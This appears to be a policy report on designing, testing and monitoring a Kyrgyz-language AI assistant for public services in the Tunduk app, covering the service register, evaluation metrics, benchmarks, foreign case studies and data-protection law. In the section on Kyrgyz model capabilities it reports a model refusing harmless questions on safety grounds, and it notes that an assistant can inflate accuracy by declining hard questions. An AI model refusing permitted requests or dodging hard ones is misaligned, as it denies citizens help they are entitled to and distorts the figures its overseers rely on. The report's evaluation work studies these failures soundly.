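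So the assistant should ask which of the two she means. A wrong guess could waste her time, because registration is a longer process. The digital ministry's procedure for registering through the state portal or the Tunduk app covers both a place of residence and a place of temporary stay. Registration may also involve somebody's consent, since Kabar's *E-notariat* lists consent to the registration of citizens among notarial acts. If she wants the certificate but the assistant assumes she wants to register, it may tell her to get a notarised consent that the certificate does not require.

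She replies that she wants the certificate. The assistant doesn't need to ask who it is for, because she has mentioned her daughter. Otherwise it would have to ask whether it was for one child or for everybody at the address. An assistant should ask a question only when different answers would lead to different replies, so it has no reason to ask for the girl's name, date of birth or identification number.

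The assistant should also ask where she will hand in the certificate, because she may not need it. If it is for her daughter's passport, the rules may have changed. According to mts.kg's *Simplified Rules for Passport Issuance and Citizen Registration*, an undated summary, children under 16 no longer need registration to get an ordinary civil passport. If another state office has asked for the certificate, that office may be able to look up the address itself. The Tunduk company reports that all state bodies are connected to the exchange system, which is meant to spare citizens from collecting certificates. A connection does not guarantee access to this record, so the assistant should suggest that she ask the office, without promising that she can skip the certificate.

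If she still needs it, the assistant finds the entry in the register and gives her the steps. 24.kg's *Two new services available in Tunduk mobile app* reports the steps the ministry announced in September 2024. The user selects "Certificate of place of registration" and indicates the child. Parents previously had to visit a public service centre.

Those steps include no uploads. To issue the certificate, the state has to know who the mother is, that the girl is her daughter, and where the girl is registered. The app identifies the mother when she signs in, and it presumably gets the other two facts from civil and address records, so the assistant should not ask for a copy of the mother's passport, the girl's birth certificate or an earlier proof of address. If the daughter does not appear in the app, perhaps because she was born abroad and a record is missing, the assistant should direct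 the mother to a public service centre.

The current fee for this certificate is unclear. 24.kg did not list one, but that does not mean the certificate is free, and no current fee turned up elsewhere. The search also found no current standard setting out the conditions, such as the age at which a parent can no longer request the certificate for a child, or whether it covers a temporary stay. Until the responsible body approves an entry with the fee and conditions, the assistant should only name the service and link to it.

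With an approved entry, the assistant's whole answer could be: "You can get this certificate in the Tunduk app. Open 'Certificate of place of registration' and choose your daughter. You do not need to upload any documents." Below this, the assistant would show the fee, the name of the body that approved the entry, the date the entry was last checked, and a button that opens the service.

### The property certificate

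The ministry announced a child's certificate of property ownership in the same notice. The steps in the app are nearly the same, except that the parent also pays a fee. In 2024 it was 170 som, paid through MegaPay or MBank, according to 24.kg. A month later the app began offering a certificate showing how many people are registered at an address, which Akchabar's *The registered person's certificate may now be obtained via the Tunduk app* (2024) describes as a service for homeowners. The table shows what is known about all three certificates.

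| | Child's place of registration | Child's property ownership | People registered at an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Chooses the child | Chooses the child and pays | Selects the service and pays |
| Fee reported in 2024 | None named | 170 som | 200 som |
| Fee today | Not found | Paid, amount not found | Not found |
| How long it is valid | Not found | Not found | One month, as of 2024 |

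The land agency's 2025 standard confirms that the property certificate is still a paid service, but it does not confirm the 170 som fee. An assistant could tell a parent that there is a fee, but it would need the agency's current price list to give the amount. A two-year-old news report is not a good enough source, even if its figure is right.

A "property certificate" falls under entry 39 of the standard, which lists twelve possible results, from an extract from the rights register to satellite station data. Three of the certificates drawn from nationwide records could fit a parent's request. One shows that a person has property rights on record now, another that they had them earlier, and the third that they have no property. The assistant should ask what the parent has to prove and explain that a certificate from one local office does not cover the whole country.

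A parent who goes to the counter has to bring more. The standard requires a person's representative to bring proof of their authority as well as the application, receipt and identity document. It does not mention parents or children. A birth certificate would presumably be enough for a parent, and a guardian would need something else, but a clerk at the land agency should confirm both before they go into the register.

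### How wrong answers arise

Users notice mistakes soonest when the assistant confuses two similar services. A parent who asks for a child's registration certificate but is sent to the certificate for the number of residents will open a screen with no child to choose. In the logs, the user follows the link, comes straight back and asks again in different words. A fee of 200 som or a validity of one month in the answer may also reveal the mistake. To fix it, Kyzmat should mark the two services in the register as easily confused and add a question that separates them ("for your child, or for everyone at the address?").

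An amended regulation is harder to spot because the old answer was once right. 24.kg's undated report *Some public services become free as Cabinet amends unified register* describes how the Cabinet replaced "fee-based" with "free of charge" in several entries on religious activities. An assistant with the old entries would keep quoting a fee. The clearest sign of an outdated entry is a difference between the fee in the answer and the amount on the payment screen, which software can check every night. Officials should then close the old entry with an end date and add a new one. They should keep the old text, because without it nobody can later check whether an answer was correct when the assistant gave it.

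The change to children's passports shows that an amendment can also affect a different service. If the summary on mts.kg is accurate, an assistant with complete information on registration certificates could still send parents to get one for a passport application that no longer requires it. Each service's entry should therefore list the other services that require its result, so that a change to the passport rules also prompts a check of the certificate entry.

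An agency's own documents sometimes contradict each other. The land agency's standard allows up to eight working hours for copies of documents from a property file, but its administrative procedure for the same service sets an overall limit of 30 minutes and attributes that limit to the standard. A language model will give the deadline in whichever text it retrieves, so users would get different answers when they repeat the question.

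Software can compare the figures for each service across an agency's texts and send any mismatch to the agency. The model should not settle it by picking a number or averaging the two. Until the agency resolves it, the assistant should give the eight hours, because the procedure is supposed to follow the standard and people who get their copies early lose nothing. The agency should also fill in the order's number, which is blank in the online copy of the standard. Only the procedure gives it, as No. 10-1/283 of 22 October 2025, so software that reads the standard alone cannot tell whether it has the approved text or a draft.

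Unstated exceptions are the worst of these problems, because retrieval cannot find a rule that nobody has written down. The property standard, for example, does not mention parents. According to mts.kg, the passport rules also had to be amended to clarify which documents prove citizenship when state databases lack the data or a person cannot show documents in the app. Before the amendment, an assistant would have given everyone the ordinary list of documents.

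A missing exception shows up when a clerk turns away somebody who brought exactly what the assistant listed. Clerks usually know these cases, so for each common service Kyzmat could ask a few experienced ones, "Who comes with the right papers and still has to go home?" The responsible agency would then need to confirm each exception and add it to the register with a question to detect it. If an exception is too rare or complicated for that, a line such as "if your child was born abroad, ask at a public service centre" is enough.

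### Who updates the register, and how quickly

Kyzmat cannot keep the rules current alone because it does not make them. The Cabinet amends the Unified Register. The land agency approves its own standards and sets its fees with the antimonopoly authority's agreement. The agency responsible for each service should therefore also be responsible for that service's entry, and the official named to update it needs a deputy to cover holidays. At the land agency, the administrative procedure already makes officials personally responsible for giving applicants correct and complete information. Kyzmat should run the register, chase overdue checks and switch off expired entries.

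For the child's registration certificate, it is unclear which body that official would work for. The Ministry of Digital Development announced the service, but none of the sources found identifies the body now responsible for its rules.

The published deadlines are far too loose for an assistant. The land agency must review its standard at least once every three years. It must also update the instructions and sample forms on its website and notice boards in a "timely" way, but the standard sets no number of days. No legal deadline for updating an assistant was found.

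If regular reviews are the only way to catch an amendment, and the amendment can come on any day, it will go unnoticed for half the review interval on average, or 18 months with a three-year review. Suppose 40 people a day ask about the affected service. The assistant would give nearly 22,000 of them an outdated answer in that time. Quarterly checks would cut the figure to about 1,800, which is still too many. Agencies therefore need to report each change as they make it, with regular checks only as a backstop.

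The following deadlines would be reasonable under general engineering practice. When an agency knows about a change before it takes effect, its official should enter the new rule by then, with a start date, so that the register switches over on the day. When somebody discovers a change late, Kyzmat should withdraw the affected answer within an hour, leaving only the link, and the agency should approve a corrected entry by the end of the next working day. Officials should reconfirm fees and document lists every three months, even if nothing seems to have changed. If they miss the date, the assistant should stop giving the list.

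Software can compare agencies' web pages each night with the previous day's copies and alert the responsible official to any difference. It should not update the register by itself, because a changed page may be a draft, contain a typing error or show a text that takes effect next year.

The assistant's answers about a service should also show relevant dates, such as when the rule took effect and when an official last checked it. Someone who sees that the last check was five months ago has a reason to call before travelling. Online certificates from the land agency's property system already show three dates: when the system issued the certificate, when the agency last updated the system, and when it last updated that property's record.

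## Testing the answers in Kyrgyz and Russian

The assistant can give wrong answers even when the register is correct. To learn how often this happens, Kyzmat needs a test set, a fixed collection of questions with answers that officials have checked. We found no test results for its assistant, so the advice on method below is general engineering practice, and the measured results all come from other systems.

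### Collecting the questions

The best test questions are the ones people already ask. Clerks at public service centres could write down questions word for word for two weeks, including those that make no sense at first, and the app's search box may hold thousands more. People often include personal details in their questions, so somebody has to remove these before the questions go into a file. Staff had to edit personal details out of a reader's comment under the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a blog post about the British government's chatbot.

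Having a language model write the questions is quicker. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) produced 22,066 questions with answers this way for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, using 2,781 pages of the British government's website. The questions imitate the style of online forum posts, mostly from Reddit, because generated questions otherwise tend to be grammatical and packed with keywords. Models are trained on far less informal Kyrgyz than informal English, so they are likely to imitate a hurried Kyrgyz speaker less well. Generated questions are still useful for rare cases that no clerk meets in those two weeks.

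Two officials should separately check each answer. For *CIVI*, a test about public services in three countries, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers compare 4,354 generated questions with the official pages, and dropped about one in 17. If a test kept that many faulty questions, its scores would not reliably distinguish an assistant that is right 93% of the time from one that is right 97% of the time. Each answer should also point to a dated entry in the service register, so that the question is rechecked whenever the entry changes.

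Every situation should appear in both Kyrgyz and Russian, and native speakers should write each version separately. A translated question keeps traces of the original's wording and can be easier or harder than one a Kyrgyz speaker would ask.

Spelling needs special care in Kyrgyz. The language has three letters that Russian lacks, ң, ү and ө, and people using a Russian keyboard often type н, у and о instead. A reader can usually guess the intended word, but some substitutions produce a different one, as with *үй* ("house") and *уй* ("cow"). Because the Tunduk app deals with both property and livestock, the assistant may mistake a question about registering a house for one about registering a cow.

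People also mix the languages. A mother might write "кызыма прописка керек" ("I need a propiska for my daughter"), with a Russian word between two Kyrgyz ones. Mixed questions should be scored separately, because including them in the Kyrgyz or Russian score would hide how well the assistant handles them. The test should also cover regional speech. *KyrgyzNLP* (Alekseev and Turatali, 2024), a survey of language technology for Kyrgyz, notes strong parallels with Kazakh, especially in the dialects of Talas. Testing only with volunteers from Bishkek would not show whether the assistant can handle those dialects.

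A random sample will contain few guardians, children born abroad or people who have lost all their papers. Kyzmat should add more of these cases and report them separately, since they will make up a larger share of the test than of real traffic.

The test set needs some questions that the assistant should not answer, such as ones about Kazakhstan's passports, ones about services with no approved register entry, and "Will I get this benefit?", which only an official can decide. It also needs attempts to trick the assistant into saying something harmful.

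The developers should see only some of the test questions, and people outside their team should keep the rest for the release test. Once developers have trained the assistant on a question, its answer to that question no longer shows how it will handle a new one. It is sensible to use the other questions to improve the assistant, as developers did in Kazakhstan. Service centre staff there put hundreds of questions a day to an early AI agent to find its weak spots, and the developers used the results to train it further, according to Astana Hub.

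### What to score

A single accuracy figure combines mistakes with very different consequences. It is better to keep these scores apart:

| Score | What the tester counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Right service | Answers that name or link to the correct service | All questions the assistant should answer |
| Complete list | Answers with every document this person needs | Questions about documents |
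| Invented requirement | Answers that demand something the rules do not (lower is better) | Questions about documents |
| Correct refusal | Replies that decline and name the right office | Questions it should decline |
| Wrong refusal | Replies that decline without reason (lower is better) | All questions the assistant should answer |
| Finished task | People who obtain the certificate or whose papers the clerk accepts | People who attempted the task |

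The property certificate requires a form, a receipt and an identity document at the counter. If the assistant lists the receipt, the identity document and a birth certificate, its precision (the share of listed items that are required) and its recall (the share of required items that it lists) are both 67%. For the applicant, the answer is wrong because it omits the form and sends them to look for a birth certificate they don't need, so it fails on both completeness and invented requirements.

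Majithia and colleagues combine precision and recall in one score. They split an answer into separate claims and count how many the official answer supports. This can overrate answers about required documents, because repeated claims count separately. If the official list is an identity document, a form and a receipt, an answer that mentions "a passport", "an ID card or passport" and "a valid identity document" makes three supported claims and gets full marks, even though it omits the form and the receipt. The researchers found few such repetitions when they checked by hand. Kyzmat's tests can avoid the problem by checking which items on the official list appear in the answer, instead of counting the answer's claims.

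Testers should also record the language of each reply. *TUMLU* (2025), a test of 38,139 questions in eight Turkic languages, not including Kyrgyz, reports that models usually chose the right option but replied in a similar, better-resourced language. If the assistant answers a Kyrgyz question in Kazakh, it may be right about the documents, but the user may still have to ask again.

### A worked example

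All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant answers 300 questions and gets 270 right, or 90%. A different 300 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result, and a 95% interval shows how much the figure could move. If testers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With p for the share of right answers and n for the number of questions, the commonly used Wilson interval is:

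(p + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + 1.96²/n)

For 270 out of 300, this gives about 86% to 93%. Now split the same answers by language:

| | Right answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 128 of 150 | 85% | 79% to 90% |
| Russian | 142 of 150 | 95% | 90% to 97% |
| Together | 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

Kyrgyz speakers received 22 wrong answers and Russian speakers 8, so the respectable total is not representative of results in Kyrgyz, the state language. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its interval runs from about 3 to 16 percentage points, even though the separate intervals for the two languages just touch.

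Overall accuracy also depends on the share of questions in each language. Half of the test questions were in Kyrgyz. If 80% of real questions were in Kyrgyz, the assistant would be right about 87% of the time.

Writing each situation in both languages helps to locate the cause. Suppose the 300 questions were 150 such pairs, and the assistant failed 5 situations in both languages, 17 only in Kyrgyz and 3 only in Russian. The 5 shared failures probably come from the register, and the 17 from the handling of Kyrgyz. If the language made no difference, a split as uneven as 17 to 3 would come up about once in 400 tests. (The interval for the total should be slightly wider in this case, because the two halves of a pair tend to fail together.)

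A complete list of documents is harder to get right than any single item on it. If a service needs five documents and the assistant gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Nearly a quarter of users would go to the counter with a faulty list. To get the whole list right 95% of the time, the assistant would have to get each document right about 99% of the time.

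Real errors are rarely independent. When software copies the whole list from one register entry, all five items tend to be right or wrong together, and the result can come close to 95%.

The assistant may answer a question correctly for one person and incorrectly for the next. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. Testers should therefore put each question to the assistant several times and pass it only if every answer is right.

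### What language models can do in Kyrgyz

Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *KyrgyzLLM-Bench*. They tested 26 language models on two question sets written in Kyrgyz and four translated from English. One of the sets written in Kyrgyz has 7,977 multiple-choice questions from the national testing programme, on school subjects and medicine. The other has 400 reading questions, each about a passage of two to five sentences from Wikipedia, the news, literature or school mathematics.

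The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. The larger models answered a sample of 100 questions per subject, while the two small models answered the full sets, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Model | School subjects and medicine | Reading a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 64% | 90% |
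| Mistral Large | 61% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 92% |
| GigaChat-2 Max | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 32% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 31% | 75% |

Every model did much better when it was given a passage containing the answer. That supports giving the model official text along with the question, though a service standard with 18 items is harder to read than a passage of a few sentences. The results also suggest that using a small model to save money on computing is risky. Qwen3-8B scored 76% on comparable English subjects, but lower in Kyrgyz. The English and Kyrgyz questions differ, so language may not account for the whole gap, but a good English score clearly doesn't reliably predict a good Kyrgyz one.

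Turatali and colleagues also show how a test can go wrong. When they put five worked examples before each reading question, the small model Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 70% to 25%. It scored zero on three of the four kinds of text, although guessing among four options would have given about 25% on each. It is therefore more likely that the model stopped giving answers in a form the scoring software could recognise than that it became worse at reading. Someone who reads Kyrgyz should check the failed answers before anyone concludes that the model's reading got worse.

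Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused some harmless Kyrgyz questions on safety grounds, which lowered its scores. An assistant with the same fault might refuse to tell a citizen how to renew a passport. Counting wrong refusals separately in each language would show whether the assistant has this problem.

These tests use multiple-choice questions on school knowledge and short passages. They don't include questions about Kyrgyz fees, documents or deadlines, or questions that mix the two languages or have missing letters. A high score makes a model a reasonable candidate, and newer models may do better, but the scores don't predict how many applicants would bring the right documents.

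### Spoken questions

People who find typing hard would probably prefer to speak to the app. Kyzmat has not announced a voice function in any source found so far. If it adds one, the assistant will have to turn speech into text before it can answer, and errors in that text can make the answer wrong.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *ufakzeka-kulak* (Teke, 2026) reports rates for a small recogniser of Turkish, a language related to Kyrgyz, of about 9% when people read sentences aloud and 38% in conversation, or nearly four errors in a ten-word question. A larger system, Whisper large-v3, did better on read sentences, with rates of 6% and 8% on two collections. Kyzmat should make its test recordings at a counter or in a kitchen, with people asking for something they need.

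Results also vary widely between languages. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) reports errors per character instead of per word. Whisper's third large version had an error rate of 3% for Catalan, about 7% for Azerbaijani, which is another Turkic language, and 208% for Amharic. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can add characters that nobody spoke.) Another system, SeamlessM4T, had a rate of 24% for Amharic. So a supplier's claim to cover a hundred languages doesn't show how well its system recognises Kyrgyz.

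Developers can train on data from related languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a paper on Bashkir, reviews earlier work in which researchers trained recognisers on Kazakh and then adapted them to nine other Turkic languages. Most of the adapted recognisers beat those trained on only one language. In another project, joint training on five Turkic languages written in Cyrillic helped all of them except Bashkir, so this approach would probably help with Kyrgyz, but it might not.

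Local developers have already done good work on the opposite task, turning Kyrgyz text into speech. The startup NineNineSix began with Kyrgyz when it built its first speech model, and its founders had earlier helped create AkylAI, a Kyrgyz-speaking smart speaker, according to Abdyldaev (2026), in *Kyrgyzstan's NineNineSix Takes On Global AI Voice Market*. A pleasant Kyrgyz voice could read the assistant's answers aloud, but it would not help the assistant understand questions, and it might make a wrong answer more convincing.

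### Tests with citizens' questions

CIVI tests something closer to the work of a government assistant. Liu and colleagues asked ten models 4,097 questions about public services in Canada, the United States and Australia. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model had to choose all the correct options and no others. The models could search the web. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 78%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions.

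The volunteers came from the researchers' own circles, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. The causes of the errors are more useful for Kyzmat than the ranking. On average, 72% of the failures happened because the model did not search or did not find the right page. When the researchers gave each model the correct page for every question it had missed, it failed on only 2% to 5% of those questions. They did not repeat the questions that the models had got right, so this figure does not measure overall accuracy, but it shows that most of the effort should go into finding the right register entry.

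Local questions were harder than national ones, with average scores of 57% and 66%. Much less is written online about Kyrgyzstan's rules than about those of the United States, so a model that searches the open web would probably do worse on them.

Majithia and colleagues tested 11 models without giving them any official text, and the models hardly ever declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, with no examples in the prompt, and one model answered everything. The models' answers contained on average between 5 and 17 more claims than the official answer. Their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1, but scores on individual questions varied widely. An assistant built on such a model needs explicit instructions about when to decline, and the test has to check that it follows them.

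### GOV.UK Chat

Britain has published more about testing its assistant than any other government covered here. GOV.UK Chat is an advisory assistant that uses official guidance to answer questions. The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots, one on a website, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and one in the government's app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks.

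The team measured accuracy using both experts and software, and the score rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question.

In the website pilot, the assistant left some questions unanswered because of how people phrased them. The team then changed it to ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, it answered about 79% of all in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90). Evaluators need both figures, because an assistant can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions.

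Users reported that the chatbot saved them time, and 73% of app users surveyed found it useful. That figure seems to come from the 45 survey responses in the app pilot, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 84%. Usability tests are better evidence of whether users can finish tasks. The team gave 99 participants five timed tasks each, and Kyzmat could do the same at its help sessions for app users.

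An outside check in May 2026 was less favourable. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes a small test on tax questions that suggested the chatbot was less than 90% accurate. It correctly explained when bank interest requires a tax return, but it told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would arise, which can be wrong.

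The testers asked the chatbot whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to return a heating payment. Its partly correct answer began with "No" and only later advised checking total income, which determines whether the person has to return the payment. Many people will stop reading at the "No", so graders should read the first sentence of every answer by itself and fail the answer if that sentence would mislead.

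### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. Journalists tested it in 2024 and found that it gave illegal advice. It suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, and it could not correctly state the minimum wage. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts these errors and reports that city officials then added disclaimers, corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

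The journalists chose their questions to expose problems, so their results do not show the chatbot's overall error rate, and it may have answered most ordinary questions well. But a labour inspector could have written the questions about tips and wages in ten minutes, and any one of the wrong answers to them should have stopped the release. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that a city commissioner had said government could not lose people's trust "even one time". The disclaimers added later did not correct the wrong answers.

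### Accuracy figures from Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the closest comparison in language and administration, but its published figures are limited. Astana Hub quotes an official who puts the accuracy of the country's first AI agent for public services at 75%. It does not say how many questions the figure is based on or what counted as a correct answer.

In a later, larger test, eGov AI's accuracy was 84% on 2,475 questions in Kazakh and 86% for a "general version", according to official slides from December 2025 cited by Ahn. The Kazakh score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Comparing the two scores is much less reliable, because the slides don't give the languages or the number of questions behind the 86%. If that score combined the Kazakh questions with an equal number in Russian, the Russian score would be 88%, and the gap between the languages would be four points instead of two.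 The rise from 75% to 84% may not reflect progress either, since the two tests may have used different questions and standards.

Ahn argues in a November 2026 article that Kazakhstan should test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian before offering it abroad. Native speakers would write the same realistic situations in both languages, and several testers would type and speak each one. Speech that mixes the two languages would form a separate group. The testers would follow each request to its outcome and check whether the assistant passes a visitor to a consultant when it should. The results would be public.

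This opinion piece offers no results of its own, but most of the design would suit Kyrgyzstan. The main change is that testers of an advisory assistant would have to take the papers it lists to a public service centre and see whether the clerk accepts them.

### A release test

Kyzmat should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a team that expects 95% and gets 91% will find reasons to accept 91%. For the Turkish recogniser, Teke set the conditions for release before training began and used the test recordings only once.

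The following marks are suggestions for an assistant that finds services and lists documents.

| What to test | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Right service | 400 situations, each in Kyrgyz and Russian | 372 in each language |
| Complete list of documents | The same 400 | 372 in each language |
| Invented requirements | The same 400 | None |
| Questions to decline | 100 in each language | 95 in each language |
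| Mixed speech | 100 | 90 |
| Finished tasks | 40 people, half using each language | More than with the app alone |

The pass mark of 372 out of 400 is 93%, and at that score the lower end of the 95% interval is just above 90%. The pass mark for invented requirements is zero, which is realistic if software copies the list straight from the register. Even if none appears in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or seven or eight people for every thousand who ask.

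Some errors should stop the release regardless of the totals, such as advising a person to break the law or misstating a deadline when missing it means permanently losing a right.

Asking each question three times produces 3,300 answers. At two minutes an answer, one person would need about 110 hours to grade them. Software can compare document lists and fees with the register, so people only need to grade the explanations and the doubtful cases. A language model can help with grading, but somebody first has to check that it grades Kyrgyz answers accurately.

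Kyzmat should grade its work with an outside partner. The computational linguistics department at the Kyrgyz State Technical University would be a good one, since 19 of its students and four supervisors, all native speakers, created the reading questions in KyrgyzLLM-Bench. A group of experienced clerks should also answer part of the test without the assistant. If they get 90%, demanding 99% from the assistant would deprive people of a useful service, but if they get 98%, an assistant at 93% would be worse for anyone who could have asked a clerk.

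If the Russian answers pass and the Kyrgyz ones do not, Kyzmat can either hold back the release or show Kyrgyz speakers only approved texts until the assistant improves. Launching because the average score across both languages is high enough would be the worst option.

### Checks after launch

Releasing the assistant without publicity allows one more check before it is announced. The British team made GOV.UK Chat available to app users on 26 March 2026 without advertising it, and announced it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance had stayed at the pilot's level, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

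Results in live use can also be worse than in the pilot. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* examines an AI tool that summarises asylum cases for British officials. Spot checks of the tool in live use found higher error rates than in the pilot. Experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries between April and July. The number checked matters more than the percentage, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the total. A random sample of two hundred answers a week is as informative for an assistant with a million users as for one with ten thousand.

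Kyzmat could have officials grade 100 randomly chosen answers in each language every week, with personal details removed. Complaints alone are a poor substitute, since most people given a wrong list will never know that the assistant caused the problem. If the normal error rate is 5%, an alarm set at ten or more errors would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year for each language. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off in just over half of weeks, so Kyzmat would usually notice within two weeks.

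Weekly samples are too small to catch a mistake in one rarely used service. To find such mistakes, software should ask the assistant a fixed question about every service each night and compare the documents and fee in its answer with the register. The full test should run again whenever Kyzmat changes the language model, its instructions or the retrieval software. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and consistency. Each change was meant to improve at least one of them without harming the others. Kyzmat could apply the same rule to each language and reject, for example, a change that gains three points in Russian but loses two in Kyrgyz.

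New kinds of failure should go into the part of the test set that developers can see. The hidden part needs new questions every few months because rules change, questions leak, and people start asking about different things. Once people trust the assistant's answers about passports, they will start asking about inheritance and divorce, and a test set from the first month will contain few of those questions.

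## Personal data, responsibility for errors and help from staff

Even if the assistant passes every test, some people will lose a day or miss a deadline because of a wrong answer, and many more will give it private information. The main Kyrgyz law on both matters is the Digital Code, Law No. 178 of 31 July 2025. It was due to take effect on 8 February 2026 and replace the 2008 law on personal information, according to *Kyrgyzstan* (2025), a guide by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). Much published advice still describes the 2008 law, so builders should check the date of any guidance they use.

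The Code's official text was not found. The fullest account found is *Цифровой кодекс*, a set of undated Russian lecture slides on ICNL's website. The slides summarise the rules and rarely cite an article, so Kyzmat's lawyers should check every duty below against the Code. The slides do cite Article 4, under which the Code overrides other acts that conflict with it.

### Whether the assistant needs to know the user

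Users are already signed in to the app when they open the assistant, so the app has to be designed to withhold their identity from it, even if the assistant reads no records. The app's server should send the assistant the question and the language, but not the user's name, identification number or phone number. A random session number, deleted when the conversation ends, is enough to link follow-up questions.

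People will type personal details into the assistant. A question such as "My son Azamat was born in 2015 and has cerebral palsy, what can we get?" contains health information about a child whom neighbours could easily identify. *Personal Data* (2026), a summary by Kyrgyzstan's National Investment Agency and the accounting firm Baker Tilly, defines personal data as any information that identifies someone directly or indirectly. Under the 2008 law, this included voice recordings and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. The new definition does not appear to be narrower, so deleting the name from a log does not make it anonymous if the IP address stays.

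Kyzmat would not normally need consent to process data for a state service. According to the slides, the legal ground is the exercise of public powers, although state bodies may not process more data than the purpose requires. The lack of a consent requirement looks like a change, because the 2008 law came with a special consent procedure for state and municipal services.

The exemption probably does not cover everything Kyzmat might want to do with a conversation. Answering a question about a passport is part of providing a service, but letting a supplier train its commercial model on that question is much harder to justify on those grounds. Kyzmat should forbid such training in the contract.

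### What the assistant may read

If the assistant adapts its answers to the user's records, two principles in the Code apply. The state may not ask people for data that its services already hold, and it may not collect more than it needs. Kyzmat can satisfy both by requesting only the facts it needs from the registers. To apply the paper-certificate exception, it needs only a yes or no on whether the user is over 50, which a register can return without the date of birth. A passport reminder needs the expiry date but not the passport number or photograph. Agencies would have to build these narrow data services for the Tunduk exchange system, which would take time, but a leak would then expose far less data.

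The language model should never choose whose record to fetch. Otherwise somebody could enter a neighbour's identification number and get the model to look up that person's record. Ordinary software should take the number from the sign-in and, when a parent asks about a child, check the family link first. It should fetch a record only when the question depends on it. Loading a full profile at sign-in would save a second or two, but it would also collect records that most conversations never use.

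The rule against asking twice also affects an assistant that reads no records. If the assistant tells a user to bring a certificate that the state already holds, the user may have a legal right to refuse. Each entry in the service register should therefore mark which documents the office has to look up itself.

### Where the model runs

In Akchabar's *From taxes to driver's licenses* (2026), President Japarov describes home-grown AI as part of the country's digital sovereignty. That is a policy aim, and no rule found so far requires Kyzmat to run the assistant inside Kyrgyzstan. It is unclear whether the state cloud, G-Cloud, has the specialised chips that a large language model needs. Separately, the government bought an Nvidia supercomputer in January 2023 to develop Kyrgyz-language AI and plans to buy more, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's exporter guide, *Kyrgyz Republic*.

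If the assistant uses a foreign provider's service, any personal details in a question leave the country. *Personal Data* lists the possible grounds for such a transfer as the person's consent, an international treaty or another basis in law. The exemption from consent for state services may not cover transfers abroad, so Kyzmat would need a legal opinion.

Maralbaeva (2025), in *Правовое регулирование трансграничной передачи персональных данных в странах ЕАЭС*, analyses a similar case under the 2008 law, in which an official uploads documents containing other people's data to ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. The upload counts as a cross-border transfer, so the official has to meet the conditions for one. The 2008 law set looser conditions for transfers to countries with adequate data protection, but Kyrgyzstan had never published a list of those countries.

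Fines for unlawful transfers range from 65,000 to 100,000 soms (about $1,140) for organisations and from 17,500 to 35,000 soms for officials, according to Maralbaeva. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces liability for violation of personal data processing rules* reports that an organisation's first fine for other breaches of the personal data rules is 65,000 soms. These fines are too small to be the deciding factor in where a national service should run its model.

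| | Model on G-Cloud or another state computer | Foreign provider's service |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in questions | Stay in the country | Go abroad unless software removes them |
| Choice of model | Models that anyone may download and run | Also the strongest commercial models |
| Cost | Chips and staff, even when few people ask | Mostly a charge for each question |
| Who repairs it | Kyzmat or another state body | The provider |
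| How the service could be lost | Broken hardware, or specialists leaving | The provider raises prices or withdraws |

Kyrgyzstan could run a capable model on servers inside the country. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, which anyone can download, came within three points of the best model on the Kyrgyz school questions, though it needs a server with several expensive chips. Keeping data in the country does not automatically make it safer. The U.S. Commerce Department describes a shortage of qualified IT staff in Kyrgyzstan's public sector, outdated or unlicensed software and underdeveloped cybersecurity. A large foreign provider may protect conversations better from theft but offer less protection from its own government.

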